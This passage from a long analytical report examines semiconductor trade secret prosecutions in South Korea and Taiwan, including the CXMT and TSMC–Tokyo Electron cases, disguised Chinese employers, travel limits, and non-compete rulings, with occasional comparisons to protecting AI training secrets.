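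Most of the other defendants say they didn't know anyone had brought the recipe to CXMT illegally, and that former Samsung engineers built the process together from experience and memory. Jeon supported this account at the first trial but later said that reconstructing the recipe from memory was impossible. The other trials, which will have to settle the point, were still under way in the autumn of 2026.

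The defence is less convincing for 615 steps with exact settings than it would be for a short idea such as an AI training trick. In a case about a short idea, prosecutors might have no notebook or photographs to use as evidence.

### Other cases of 2026

Most other recent cases involve less famous technology, and several are about whether the law covers what the defendant took. In May 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the acquittal of a former Samsung Engineering employee who took technology for making ultrapure water, which chip factories use to clean wafers, to a Chinese consulting firm. According to Financial News' *Supreme Court Says Semiconductor 'Ultra-Pure Water Technology' Also Qualifies* (2026), the court sent the case back because the Industrial Technology Protection Act could apply.

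In June an appeal court upheld prison terms over the leak of wafer polishing technology. A researcher had given the technology to a Chinese company after missing a promotion, 서울신문 reported, and the court increased the accomplices' sentences because they had planned and organised the crime.

An SK hynix engineer was sentenced to 18 months for copying secret material on image sensors to get a job with a Huawei subsidiary. Part of the case concerned hybrid bonding, which joins chips directly without solder. The appeal court held that judges must decide whether hybrid bonding was a protected advanced technology as of the time of the offence, according to 서울신문's *중국이 무섭게 추격하는데…SK하이닉스 비밀 빼낸 전 직원의 형량* (2026). As in Taiwan, adding a technology to a list therefore doesn't affect earlier thefts.

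In October 2026 prosecutors in Daejeon charged three former employees of a South Korean maker of probe cards, which connect a testing machine to the chips on a wafer. The three had moved to a Chinese company and allegedly developed its products using their old employer's technical data. The data concerned a designated advanced technology, a category separate from the national core list. One of the three is in detention.

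The case began with a tip from an intelligence agency, as Kim's did. The intellectual property ministry's investigators identified the suspects, and prosecutors then added a charge under the Industrial Technology Protection Act (윤, 2026, *반도체 검사 부품 첨단기술 중국서 무단 사용…3명 재판행*). After a change to the rules of criminal procedure, prosecutors had the ministry analyse more of the technical data before filing the charges. If the allegations are true, the Chinese company used the data before the police arrested anyone.

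**Samsung Display and Samsung SDS.** In November 2026 prosecutors in eastern Seoul charged seven people and their company, which supplies software that runs automated factories. The prosecutors allege two separate schemes.

Four of the seven allegedly tried to take process data for Samsung Display's eighth-generation LCD panels, a national core technology, to help them build an automation system for a Chinese display maker. Samsung Display was selling the production equipment, and the supplier's staff had come to inspect it. Prosecutors say that on three occasions they compressed log files and hid them where they would not be erased when Samsung's data was deleted. They were caught before they could take the files.

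The other three, including a former chief executive, allegedly kept using Samsung SDS's source code for factory automation after their contract to resell the software ended. Asia News reports that the company used the code in 33 projects abroad and ten in South Korea, and gave a Chinese display maker material that contained the core source code.

Of the South Korean cases, these charges involve the material most like an AI developer's. A log file automatically records what a machine did and when, and an expert can use it to work out how the owner sets up a process. Logs from training an AI model could reveal a good deal in the same way. 서울신문's *삼성 핵심기술 中 반출 시도…공소청, 업체 임직원 7명 기소* (2026) reports that the investigation identified both the log files and the code as trade secrets. A court has yet to rule on whether they are. None of the seven defendants is in detention.

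A Supreme Court decision reported on 1 December 2026 should help prosecutors. The defendants had leaked a chip company's sales data to a Chinese competitor, and a lower court had acquitted them on some charges. According to Busan Ilbo, the Supreme Court held that information can be a trade secret even if most employees can see it on the company's internal network. The decision matters for source code that many employees can open, although the owner must still keep outsiders from accessing it.

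### Whether prosecution slowed CXMT

The dates suggest that the criminal cases came too late to stop CXMT from using what it had obtained.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2016 | CXMT begins |
| September 2016 | Park allegedly copies Samsung's recipe by hand |
| 2018 | CXMT orders equipment for a full production line |
| 2022 or 2023 | Investigators find photographs of the recipe |
| 2023 | CXMT starts mass production of 18-nanometre DRAM |
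| 2024 | Prosecutors indict Kim |
| February 2025 | A court convicts Kim |
| December 2025 | Prosecutors announce charges against ten more people |
| April 2026 | A court convicts Jeon |

Nobody was charged until CXMT was mass-producing the chips, and Jeon was convicted more than nine years after the alleged copying. Kim and Jeon had done their main work for CXMT long before they went to prison. The later defendants might have been more useful to the company, but even they allegedly helped with a process it had finished developing.

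CXMT has kept growing during the trials. 유 put its share of the world DRAM market at about 5% in July 2026, and Tom's Hardware put it at 10% in September. The two figures may use different measures, so they don't show that the share doubled in two months. A ZDNet Korea headline put CXMT's forecast revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at 23 trillion won, up 600% on a year earlier. Much of that increase probably comes from the AI boom, but these figures show no sign that the arrests seriously damaged CXMT.

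The threat of prosecution made people at CXMT more secretive but didn't stop them. Jeon confirmed that the company instructed staff to assume that Samsung and the National Intelligence Service were always nearby. Staff were to send four hearts on the Chinese messaging service WeChat if they were arrested or barred from travelling. According to 채, executives used the code name "Yellow Mountain" for Samsung, and some South Koreans joined under the name of a fertiliser company. Some engineers may have refused CXMT's offers for fear of arrest, but they don't appear in court records.

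South Korean courts also have little power over the company itself. As with Fujian Jinhua in the Micron case, convicting engineers doesn't stop a factory in China from using a process.

The investigation into Chengdu Gaozhen may have come early enough to prevent mass production. The company's plant had made only test chips when it stopped, and the company depended heavily on its founder, who was under investigation in South Korea. But it isn't clear how much the police contributed to the stoppage, since a new memory maker can easily run out of money for other reasons.

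### How much of CXMT's rise came from the leaks

There is good evidence that Samsung's recipe left the company. Investigators found photographs of it, and the court that convicted Jeon concluded that the technology had leaked and that CXMT's staff had used it. The change in CXMT's recipe also suggests this, though prosecutors' figures for it are still in dispute in the other trials. The number of steps rose by about 15%, and the real change may have been larger, because copied settings could also have improved existing steps.

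It is much harder to say how much this helped. According to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026), Jeon testified that the leaked technology let CXMT skip years of research. That is plausible for a company that was only months old when it allegedly obtained the recipe. Yet the alleged plan was to make 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018, and CXMT didn't mass-produce 18-nanometre DRAM until 2023. The recipe evidently wasn't enough, because the company still had to install the equipment, adapt the process to it, and raise the share of chips that worked.

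CXMT also had a great deal of state money, licensed patents that had belonged to the bankrupt German memory maker Qimonda, and many experienced South Korean engineers. Some of what those engineers contributed was general skill that they could lawfully use. The trials don't separate the effect of the stolen material from the effects of these other advantages, because a court only has to decide whether a defendant broke the law.

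Prosecutors tend to skip this question when they estimate the damage. They say the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone, about three times what it had spent on developing the process. The leak could have caused so large a loss only if CXMT would have sold far fewer chips that year without it. The authorities also say the leak helped China develop high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM used with AI chips. Experience with ordinary DRAM may well have helped, but high-bandwidth memory also needs stacking and packaging techniques that a recipe for 18-nanometre DRAM wouldn't contain.

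The leak most likely saved CXMT a good deal of time on its first modern process, and money and hiring probably explain much of the rest of its progress. To prevent that gain, investigators would probably have had to find the copied recipe before CXMT ordered its equipment in 2018, at least four years earlier than they did.

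## Taiwan's first prosecutions over TSMC's secrets, 2025 and 2026

Taiwan's first case under its 2022 law moved much faster than the CXMT cases. A former TSMC engineer began photographing the company's files in August 2023, TSMC complained to the authorities in July 2025, and by the end of July 2026 the main sentences were final. The secrets went to Tokyo Electron, which supplies TSMC and is Japan's largest maker of chip manufacturing equipment.

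### How the files left TSMC

Chen Li-ming worked on chip yields, the share of chips that function, at TSMC's Fab 12 before joining the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. The subsidiary wanted its machines used at more steps of TSMC's newest processes. According to prosecutors, from 2023 to 2025 he repeatedly asked engineers still at TSMC for technical secrets, so that Tokyo Electron could improve its etching machines and qualify them for mass production of 2-nanometre chips (謝, 2026, *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*). These machines remove material from a wafer to leave the pattern of the circuit.

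The news site Domino Theory describes how Chen Li-ming obtained the information, drawing on the court's summary of the facts. In August 2023 Chen Li-ming met a former colleague, Wu Ping-chun, in a visitors' meeting room at TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu. Wu opened a file on the 2-nanometre process on his work laptop and let Chen Li-ming photograph the screen with his phone. In May 2025 Chen Li-ming did much the same at the home of another engineer, Ko Yi-ping, who opened the file by remote access.

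From May 2024, a third TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, used an unsuspecting colleague's password to enter the company's database. He sent Chen Li-ming pictures of confidential files, so they did not need to meet.

Photographs of a screen bypass any control on copying or downloading, as the handwritten pages allegedly did at Samsung. But the TSMC engineers first had to open the documents on the company's systems, which kept records. *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026) reports that internal monitoring detected "abnormal access" to confidential files, and that TSMC filed a criminal complaint on 8 July 2025. Investigators conducted searches and interviews from 25 to 28 July, and a court approved the detention of Chen Li-ming, Wu and Ko without outside contact.

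On 7 August Tokyo Electron confirmed that a former employee of its Taiwanese subsidiary was involved in the TSMC breach. The company had dismissed the employee and was cooperating with the authorities, according to TVBS News' *Tokyo Electron employee involved in TSMC tech breach* (2025).

TSMC's monitoring worked, but it took almost two years from the first meeting. A competitor could have learned a good deal in that time.

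### Three rounds of charges

Prosecutors charged Chen Li-ming, Wu and Ko on 27 August 2025, seven weeks after TSMC's complaint. They asked for prison terms of 14 years for Chen, nine for Wu and seven for Ko, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026).

On 2 December prosecutors also charged Tokyo Electron Taiwan and sought a fine of NT$120 million, about $3.8 million. They charged the company with failing to prevent the thefts, as Taipei Times' *Taiwan charges Tokyo Electron in TSMC secrets theft case* (2025) explains. They didn't accuse it of ordering them.

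The last charges came on 5 January 2026, after investigators found more TSMC secrets in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's storage. Prosecutors again charged Chen Li-ming and the storage's owner, Tokyo Electron Taiwan, and added two defendants, Chen Wei-chieh and a Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee, Lu Yi-yin.

The court identified Chen Wei-chieh's files as belonging to the 14-angstrom process. An angstrom is a tenth of a nanometre, so this is a 1.4-nanometre process, one generation beyond the 2-nanometre one, which made this the more valuable of the two thefts. Focus Taiwan's *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft* (2026) describes the material as "14-nanometer" technology, which would make it more than a decade old. The confusion probably arose because the relevant entry on Taiwan's list covers processes of "14 nanometres and below".

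It also seems to have come to light mainly because people talked. Lu had deleted Chen Li-ming's photographs of TSMC documents. They later reappeared for reasons nobody has explained, and Lu told her employer, which told the investigators. Chen Li-ming, by then in custody, identified Chen Wei-chieh as an accomplice. The borrowed password may be one reason TSMC's monitoring had not led to Chen Wei-chieh in July, since the records would have pointed to the colleague.

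Chen Wei-chieh replaced his phone and work laptop soon after learning that Chen Li-ming was under investigation, according to the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court's detention ruling of 27 March 2026. The court cited records of the laptop's disposal and of the change in the phone's serial number as reasons to keep him in custody.

### The judgment of 27 April 2026

The trial ended on 26 March, and the court announced its judgment a month later. It convicted every defendant.

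| Defendant | Role | Sentence | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Left TSMC for Tokyo Electron Taiwan | 10 years | Final since 30 July 2026 |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC engineer | 6 years | Final since 30 July 2026 |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer | 3 years | Final, no appeal |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer | 2 years | Final, no appeal |
| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee | 10 months, suspended for three years | Appeal pending on 30 July 2026 |
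| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Employer of Chen Li-ming and Lu | Fine of NT$150 million, suspended for three years | Final, no appeal |

Chen Li-ming received the longest term because he had committed five offences, four by photographing files and one by receiving files from Chen Wei-chieh. The court sentenced him to 10 years, four fewer than prosecutors had requested before they charged him over Chen Wei-chieh's files. It gave him some credit for naming his accomplice.

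Ko and Chen Wei-chieh were convicted of the same offence, stealing a core technology secret for use abroad, but Chen Wei-chieh's sentence was three times as long. Ko confessed, helped to clarify the facts and obtained a letter of forgiveness from TSMC. Chen Wei-chieh admitted only what the court called objective facts and had no such letter, and the files in his case were more sensitive.

Ko's confession brought his sentence down to two years, below the three-year minimum. Taiwanese courts can suspend a sentence that short, although the court apparently didn't suspend his. The three-year minimum therefore guarantees prison only for defendants who contest the charge.

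TSMC's forgiveness had considerable influence over how long its former engineers would spend in prison. That is a little odd in a national security case, since prosecutors didn't need the company's complaint to bring these charges. An employer with that influence can get cooperation quickly, but it could also pressure an employee with a reasonable defence.

On 30 July 2026, the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh. It found no error in the lower court's findings of fact or application of the law, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. Prosecutors had not appealed, although the sentences for Wu and Ko were less than half as long as those prosecutors had sought.

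Lu's appeal was still before the Supreme Court that day, and the court seems not to have ruled by early December. The appeal concerns the destruction of evidence, so it won't settle any questions about protecting core technology. To keep her sentence suspended, Lu must pay NT$1 million (about $32,000) to the treasury and attend six classes on the law.

### Why a Japanese recipient was enough

The case did not test Taiwan's economic espionage offence, with its five-year minimum, because Tokyo Electron is a private company and prosecutors did not claim that the Japanese government was behind the thefts. They relied on the neighbouring offence of taking a core technology secret with the intention of using it abroad. For a conviction, the court had to find four things:

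- the information was TSMC's trade secret
- it belonged to a technology on the official list
- the defendant had copied, obtained or disclosed it without permission
- the defendant intended someone to use it outside Taiwan

According to the detention ruling, prosecutors used confidentiality agreements, chat messages, emails, pictures of the documents, and records from the system that monitors TSMC's staff accounts to prove these points against Chen Wei-chieh. The agreements and the monitoring were evidence both of the theft and of the reasonable measures that trade secret law requires from the owner, so a company without them would have had trouble proving either.

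For the second point, prosecutors had a letter from the economics ministry about the listed technology. The information fell under Item 19, the 14-nanometre entry, which already covered the 14-angstrom process. Experts would probably argue more over an entry for AI training methods, because no single number separates a frontier method from an ordinary one.

Chen Wei-chieh admitted copying the files and sending them to Chen Li-ming, but denied the national security offence. He could most obviously contest the intention to use the secrets abroad, since Chen Li-ming worked in Taiwan, for a Taiwanese subsidiary, on machines meant for factories in Taiwan. But a Japanese company was going to use the information to improve its machines, and Domino Theory considers the company's foreign base crucial to the prosecution.

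If Chen Li-ming had taken the same files to a Taiwanese equipment maker for use only in Taiwan, he would have faced only ordinary trade secret charges.

Wu was convicted of both the national security offence and the older offence of taking an ordinary trade secret for use abroad. He met Chen Li-ming in August 2023, four months before Taiwan published its first list, which probably explains the older charge.

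Chang Chung-hsin, a legal scholar who used to work on trade secrets at Taiwan's intellectual property office, writes in *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* (2026) that Taiwan's trade secret laws were a response to China. He notes that the two most prominent cases of 2025 instead involved a Japanese partner and an American competitor, and concludes that a thief may as easily come from an ally as from a hostile power. A country adopting the same law for AI should therefore expect to use it against companies from allied countries.

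### Tokyo Electron's penalty and its denial

The court suspended the company's fine of NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) on condition that it pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury within a year. These payments equal the fine, so the suspension saves the company no money, but two-thirds of the money goes to TSMC.

The fine for one theft of this kind is normally capped at NT$50 million, so the total probably covers several offences. The total is still small for a company of Tokyo Electron's size. The threat to its relationship with TSMC, a major customer, was presumably a much stronger reason to cooperate than the fine. The subsidiary and its parent settled with TSMC, and the court gave the subsidiary credit for cooperating and for its new preventive measures.

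After the indictments in 2025, Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that TSMC's 2-nanometre technology had leaked to third parties. In April 2026 it said that neither the parent company nor the subsidiary had been involved as an organisation, and that it took the finding of inadequate supervision "with the utmost seriousness".

These statements do not show whether Tokyo Electron used the secrets itself. A company can keep a secret from third parties and still use it, and the purpose of taking the files was to improve Tokyo Electron's own machines. TSMC similarly told the court that the secrets had gone no further than Tokyo Electron Taiwan and its Japanese parent, and that Tokyo Electron was a supplier and not a competitor. TSMC had little reason to play down the theft before the settlement, but afterwards both companies had an interest in treating the matter as closed.

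The court said Chen Li-ming had endangered Taiwan's industrial competitiveness and economic security by creating a risk that the secrets would leak further. It didn't need to find that anyone had used them or that they had reached a rival. This makes the offence much easier to prove, since evidence of use would mostly have been in Japan. It also makes the ten-year sentence weak evidence of how much harm TSMC suffered.

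### The first case with a link to China

On 20 July 2026, ten days before the Supreme Court's decision, prosecutors indicted a former TSMC manager for allegedly trying to leak core technologies to China, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (2026). This was the kind of case that legislators had expected.

*Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) describes the defendant as a deputy manager who allegedly copied 21 confidential documents. The case is linked to a Chinese company that analyses semiconductor materials. It grew out of an investigation into an alleged espionage network connected to the Chinese military, so the authorities seem to have found the suspected theft while looking for something else. South Korean investigators found the photographs of Samsung's recipe in a similar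 way.

Reports differ on how many people prosecutors charged. Charlene Chen (2026), writing in the trade publication DIGITIMES, counts four former TSMC employees in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*. Most other outlets mention only the manager, possibly because the others face lesser charges.

The charge appears to be the same as in the Tokyo Electron case. ABC Color's *La Fiscalía taiwanesa acusa a un exdirectivo de TSMC* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, says that the secrets were meant for use in China, which is close to the wording of the offence with the three-year minimum. If prosecutors chose this charge over economic espionage despite the alleged military connection, that would suggest that a link to the Chinese state is hard to prove.

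No verdict had been reported by early December 2026. The accusation is of an attempt, so the court could convict even if nothing reached China. Catching someone at that stage would help TSMC more than a long sentence imposed after its secrets had reached China.

### An engineer at Nanya

On 10 August 2026 prosecutors in New Taipei charged a former senior engineer at Nanya Technology, a Taiwanese DRAM maker. They say the engineer secretly filmed confidential information, hoping to get a highly paid job in China, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026).

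Prosecutors probably charged the engineer under the Trade Secrets Act rather than the National Security Act, since a district prosecutors' office brought the charges, whereas the intellectual property branch of the High Prosecutors Office handled the Tokyo Electron case. If the Trade Secrets Act applies and prosecutors allege that the engineer intended to use the data in China, the engineer faces one to ten years in prison. This case too seems to be awaiting trial.

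An older case shows why a DRAM maker may have to rely on the ordinary Trade Secrets Act. In February 2024, Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld a defendant's conviction under the Act for copying slides that introduced Nanya's 20-nanometre process, with the intent to use them in China. Item 19 would not cover that process even if the theft happened today, because the process is too old.

### Lo Wei-jen's move to Intel

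The inquiry into Lo Wei-jen could become the most important of these cases for workers in advanced industries. As a senior TSMC executive, Lo helped bring the company's 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre processes into mass production. He joined the American chipmaker Intel soon after leaving, and TSMC has accused him of passing its trade secrets to Intel.

Prosecutors were still investigating in April 2026. *Taiwan Erases TSMC Executive From ITRI Website After He Joined Intel* (Zafar, 2026) reports that by mid-July the authorities had begun to seize Lo's shares and real estate. The Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a Taiwanese research body, had removed Lo from its website. A seizure at this stage can preserve property for a later judgment, but it doesn't establish that he did anything wrong. There seems to have been no indictment since.

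Chang's article treats the dispute as both civil and criminal. The civil side depends on what Lo promised TSMC and what he took with him. Under the National Security Act, prosecutors could charge Lo with the offence of which the Tokyo Electron defendants were convicted, because Intel is abroad and its 2-nanometre-class processes compete with TSMC's. But they would have to show that Lo copied, disclosed or otherwise misused a particular secret, because taking a job at Intel is not one of the four acts that the statute punishes.

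A case against Lo should be harder to prove than the one against Chen Li-ming, in which prosecutors had photographs, chat messages and confessions. An executive who spent years directing the work on several generations of chips would be valuable to a competitor even if he took no documents. AI researchers would learn more about their own position from how prosecutors separate Lo's general experience from TSMC's secrets than from more cases about photographed files.

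### Faster and harsher than South Korea

Chen Li-ming's case took less than 13 months from TSMC's complaint to the final judgment. The main South Korean cases over Samsung's memory technology have taken much longer.

| Case | First taking | Investigators learn of it | First conviction | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming, Taiwan | August 2023 | July 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026: 10 years, final |
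| Kim, South Korea | 2016 | 2022 or 2023 | February 2025 | April 2026: 6 years and 4 months |
| Jeon, South Korea | 2016 | 2022 or 2023 | April 2026 | October 2026: 5 years |

Court structure explains part of the difference. In Taiwan, the specialist court held the only full trial and appeals went straight to the Supreme Court, while Kim's case needed four rulings from three courts. Countries that want quick decisions could copy this part of Taiwan's law without its list of core technologies.

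The Taiwanese judges probably also worked quickly because of detention rules. During a first trial, a court can hold a defendant for three months and then extend the detention by up to two months at a time. It can grant only three extensions if the offence carries a maximum sentence of ten years or less. Chen Li-ming had been in the court's custody since 1 September 2025, and the March 2026 ruling extended his detention for the third time. If the court had not reached a judgment by the end of May, it would probably have had to release him.

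The rest of the difference has more to do with the facts of the cases. TSMC had its own records and went to the authorities. The suspects were in Taiwan, three of the four engineers confessed at some stage, and the company that received the secrets handed over evidence. In the CXMT cases, the engineer accused of copying the recipe is in hiding, most of the evidence of its use is inside a Chinese factory, and CXMT has no reason to help.

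Taiwan was also slow when the facts were less favourable. The investigation in the older Nanya case began in 2017, and the final judgment came more than six years later. The Micron case took over four years from the first charges to the appeal ruling. One quick case is weak evidence that the 2022 law has made Taiwanese justice faster in general, and the China-linked case will be a better test.

Taiwan's sentences also look heavier than South Korea's, but its terms for a single offence ran from two to six years, close to what Kim and Jeon received. Chen Li-ming received ten years for five offences combined, after giving secrets to a supplier, with no evidence that a competitor ever saw them. Kim received little more than six years in a case where the recipient went on to mass-produce the chips. The South Korean courts, however, were judging conduct from before parliament set a minimum term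 for leaks of core technology.

All four Taiwanese engineers went to prison, while South Korean judges suspended 80% of prison terms, but this comparison is also misleading. The South Korean figure covers eight years of leaks of every kind, including minor ones, whereas the four Taiwanese sentences come from one case about the country's most valuable technology. Taiwanese judges also suspended sentences in the Micron case, under the old law.

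### What a few cases can show about deterrence

Tai Chih-yen, deputy director at the Taiwanese think tank CIER, predicted that the Tokyo Electron case would have a "chilling effect" on the whole semiconductor supply chain (interview with Wu and Chi, *Taiwan Charges Tokyo Electron Over TSMC 2nm Trade Secrets Leak*). Tai thinks companies will have to check whether their employees, especially those hired from other firms, are improperly exchanging information with people elsewhere.

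That is plausible for suppliers, which have offices in Taiwan and need TSMC's business, but less plausible for a Chinese company that Taiwan's courts can't reach. Tai also made this forecast before the verdict. A chilling effect could lead engineers to share less of what they are allowed to share, and TSMC and its suppliers need to keep exchanging information because chip equipment has to fit the process it is used in.

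The law did not deter the Tokyo Electron defendants. Chen Wei-chieh and Ko both started after its offences took effect in December 2023, and Chen Li-ming, who had started earlier, went on collecting files until 2025. However, nobody had been convicted under the law at the time, and engineers may have known little about it. A fairer test of deterrence would look at people who had the chance to steal secrets after the arrests of July 2025 or the sentences of April 2026.

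The new indictments can't provide that test. They show when prosecutors acted, but the thefts may have happened well before the Tokyo Electron case became public.

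## Limits on engineers' travel, job changes and disclosures

Prosecutors can act only once an engineer has taken a secret or tried to, but South Korea and Taiwan also restrict what engineers may do before then. Taiwan controls some researchers' travel to China and looks for Chinese companies that hire engineers through disguised local firms. South Korea relies more on contracts that keep engineers from working for competitors. These rules are easier to enforce than the theft laws because nobody has to prove that a secret leaked, but for the same reason they affect people who have taken nothing.

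### Permission to enter China

Taiwan's legislature passed the travel rule in May 2022, on the same day as the National Security Act amendments. The rule is part of the law on relations with China, usually called the Cross-Strait Act. According to the Taipei Times, the rule covers people whose business involves core technologies and sets fines of up to NT$10 million (about $340,000) for unapproved trips.

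Taiwan's travel rule covers only people who work on government-funded research into core technologies, or who did so within the past three years (Mao, Yu and Tien 2026, *Taiwan Trends and Developments*). They must apply for approval before entering China. The three-year period matters most for people who resign to take a job there, since they could otherwise avoid the rule by leaving first.

Because of the funding condition, a TSMC engineer needs no permission under this rule if the company paid for the research itself. The rule also wouldn't have hindered the engineers in the Tokyo Electron case, who showed or sent their files to a contact in Taiwan. A recruiter from China can still meet a researcher in Singapore or Tokyo, or on a video call. Most AI developers rely on private money, so a copy of this rule would cover few of the people who know their important secrets.

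The travel limits could also make state-funded projects less attractive to scientists. The limits last for three years after the work ends and don't apply to similar research done with private money.

### Employers in disguise

An engineer can work for a Chinese company without leaving Taiwan, sometimes without knowing it. *166 Investigations, 36 Convictions* (Edwards 2026), drawing on reporting by the news site Rest of World, describes the case of a 32-year-old chip designer in Hsinchu. In the spring of 2020 he joined Blue Ocean Smart System, apparently an American company, to work on an AI chip for $120,000 a year, about twice the industry average. He eventually noticed that he had never spoken to an American colleague and that everyone who received his code and designs at weekly meetings was in Nanjing. Investigators raided the office in August 2021 and alleged that it was a front for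 a Nanjing company with almost the same name, and the office then shut down.

The usual charge in such cases is operating without a permit. As Edwards explains, the Cross-Strait Act requires Chinese businesses in every industry to get permission before they open in Taiwan. In 2019, Taiwan raised the maximum fine for unauthorised Chinese investment from NT$600,000 to NT$25 million. Since 2022, anyone who lends their name to an unapproved Chinese business has faced up to three years in prison or a fine of NT$15 million.

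Prosecutors and investigators describe several disguises:

- Gongjin Electronics, which makes networking equipment, first applied openly, and Taiwan rejected it over alleged ties to the Chinese military. It allegedly came back through a foreign investment structure with a Japanese representative, while its operating money still came from China.
- SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, allegedly set up a subsidiary that posed as a Samoan company, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*.
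- The phone maker OnePlus allegedly used a Hong Kong shell company to hire more than 70 engineers and sent NT$2.3 billion (about $70 million) to a secret branch, according to Outlook Business' *Taiwan Issues Arrest Warrant for OnePlus CEO Pete Lau*. Prosecutors have charged two Taiwanese citizens in that case.
- Tongfang, which belongs to China's state nuclear corporation, allegedly set up a Taiwanese company that hired away a research team of nearly 100 people, the Taipei Times reported in 2024.

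In another case from 2024, investigators said the chip company HestiaPower had received money from a Chinese state chip fund through overseas shell companies. Tracing money this way can establish the link to the Chinese state that an economic espionage charge requires. But prosecutors would still have to show that someone had misused a listed secret, and hiring a research team doesn't prove that.

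Cheng Lun Huang, a senior prosecutor in Hsinchu, told Rest of World that trade secret violations are much harder to prove than illegal Chinese operations, because it is usually clear whether a company has the approvals it needs. His office prosecutes roughly 70% of its cases of illegal Chinese operations and about 20% of its trade secret cases.

The easier charge, lending a name, carries at most three years in prison, which is the minimum for taking a core technology secret for use abroad. A raid may also come late, and closing an office doesn't recover designs its engineers have already sent to China. The OnePlus operation had allegedly been running since 2014, but its existence became widely known only in late 2025.

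### How large the campaign is

The Ministry of Justice Investigation Bureau, roughly Taiwan's equivalent of the FBI, began a special operation against hidden Chinese investment in 2020. Over six years it completed 166 investigations of technology companies suspected of concealing ties to China. That is about 28 a year, consistent with the "around 25 to 30" that one of its investigators gave AFP in August 2025, according to Space Daily.

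Rest of World found court records for 36 of the 166 cases. All 36 ended in convictions for operating without approval, and 33 of the companies did research or chip design. These figures don't give a conviction rate, because Taiwanese cases become public only after a judgment and some of the other cases may still be in court.

Edwards writes that the campaign peaked in 2021, when the bureau raided 100 companies, but these were probably investigations, most of which hadn't yet led to a raid. In April 2022 a senior bureau official said it had begun looking into about 100 companies and had raided or questioned the owners of 27 others, the Taipei Times reported. If the 100 were investigations, the drop since 2021 may be much smaller than it looks, and it is weak evidence that Chinese firms have given up.

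The bureau still announces large sweeps. In March 2026 it searched 49 locations and questioned 90 people in connection with 11 Chinese firms, according to Wen-Yee Lee of Reuters. Between mid-July and early August it searched another 64 locations and questioned 114 people about 17 firms. None of the 17 firms had been convicted when The Next Web published *Taiwan is investigating 17 Chinese firms for poaching its chip talent*.

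### What recruiters pay

John Chen, a director of the Taiwanese chip design company MicroIP, told Rest of World that Chinese offers are often five times the Taiwanese salary. He had also heard of offers of ten times, but the better documented figures are lower. Blue Ocean paid about double the average, and South Korean prosecutors say that three managers at CXMT earned three to five times their Samsung salaries.

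Employers find it hard to match even an offer of triple pay for hundreds of engineers. South Korean companies have instead tried paying people not to join a competitor.

### Contracts not to join a competitor

South Korean display makers usually ask departing engineers to stay away from competitors for one or two years. *연봉 1년치 줘도 못막은 중국행* (김, 2026) describes a recent case over such a contract. An engineer left Samsung Display in January 2021 after almost 18 years with the company and its predecessor. The engineer had worked on yields for flexible OLED panels and later on the reliability of panels for Apple. Samsung Display paid the engineer a year's salary, just over 100 million won (about $70,000), for a promise not to join competitors in South Korea or China.

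By then the engineer had been looking into Chinese display companies for eight months and had asked a headhunter about one of them, Tianma. The engineer was sending Tianma application documents that same month, flew to China in April and started at Tianma in May.

Samsung Display sued, and the engineer argued that the contract was void because it restricted the freedom to choose an occupation and the ability to earn a living, and that the penalty was excessive. On 15 October 2026 the Suwon District Court ruled for the company. It ordered the engineer to return the year's salary and pay two more years' salary as a penalty. The judges thought a two-year ban was reasonable given how long competitors take to develop and mass-produce a panel. They accepted the size of the penalty because leaks are likely when key staff join a competitor, and a company can rarely prove afterwards what leaked or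 what it lost.

This reasoning helps employers a good deal, because Samsung Display had to show only that the engineer had gone to work at Tianma, not that the engineer had told Tianma anything. But the contract didn't keep the engineer from joining Tianma, and the judgment came more than five years later, long after the two-year ban had expired. A penalty of two years' salary also may not deter an engineer who is offered three times the old pay, and would earn that much extra in the first year.

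An injunction can work sooner. In July 2026 the same court barred two former Samsung designers of NAND flash memory from working for SK hynix or its affiliates until 30 April 2027 (Wang 2026, *South Korean court bars former Samsung NAND designers*). According to the Chinese technology site TMTPost, the two had spent 10 or 11 years in Samsung's memory division and moved to SK hynix in February. Samsung had asked the court to enforce a two-year ban, which it cut to 18 months.

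The court noted that the NAND design technology was a national core technology. SK hynix is South Korean, so the dispute involved no leak abroad. Designation can therefore strengthen an employer's position against staff even when they move to a domestic competitor. An AI company might welcome that effect, but researchers who want to move between domestic companies would have reason to oppose it.

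The designers had been at SK hynix for about five months when the court issued the order. The 18-month ban began around the end of October 2025, counting back from its end date, so almost half of it had passed before the court imposed it.

### Specialists whom companies designate

The Strategic Industries Act also lets holders of strategic technologies designate a key employee as "special personnel", which may prevent that person from moving to a foreign company in the same industry for a certain period, according to Lee & Ko's note for Chambers. Holders must manage departures, for example by having staff acknowledge that their duty of confidentiality continues after they leave.

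In South Korea, the company chooses which engineers to restrict, whereas in Taiwan the state decides who needs permission to travel. An employer knows better than a ministry which engineers matter, but it also has a commercial interest in keeping all of them. Lee & Ko found very few precedents under the Act when it was new, so it was unclear how long a restriction courts would accept.

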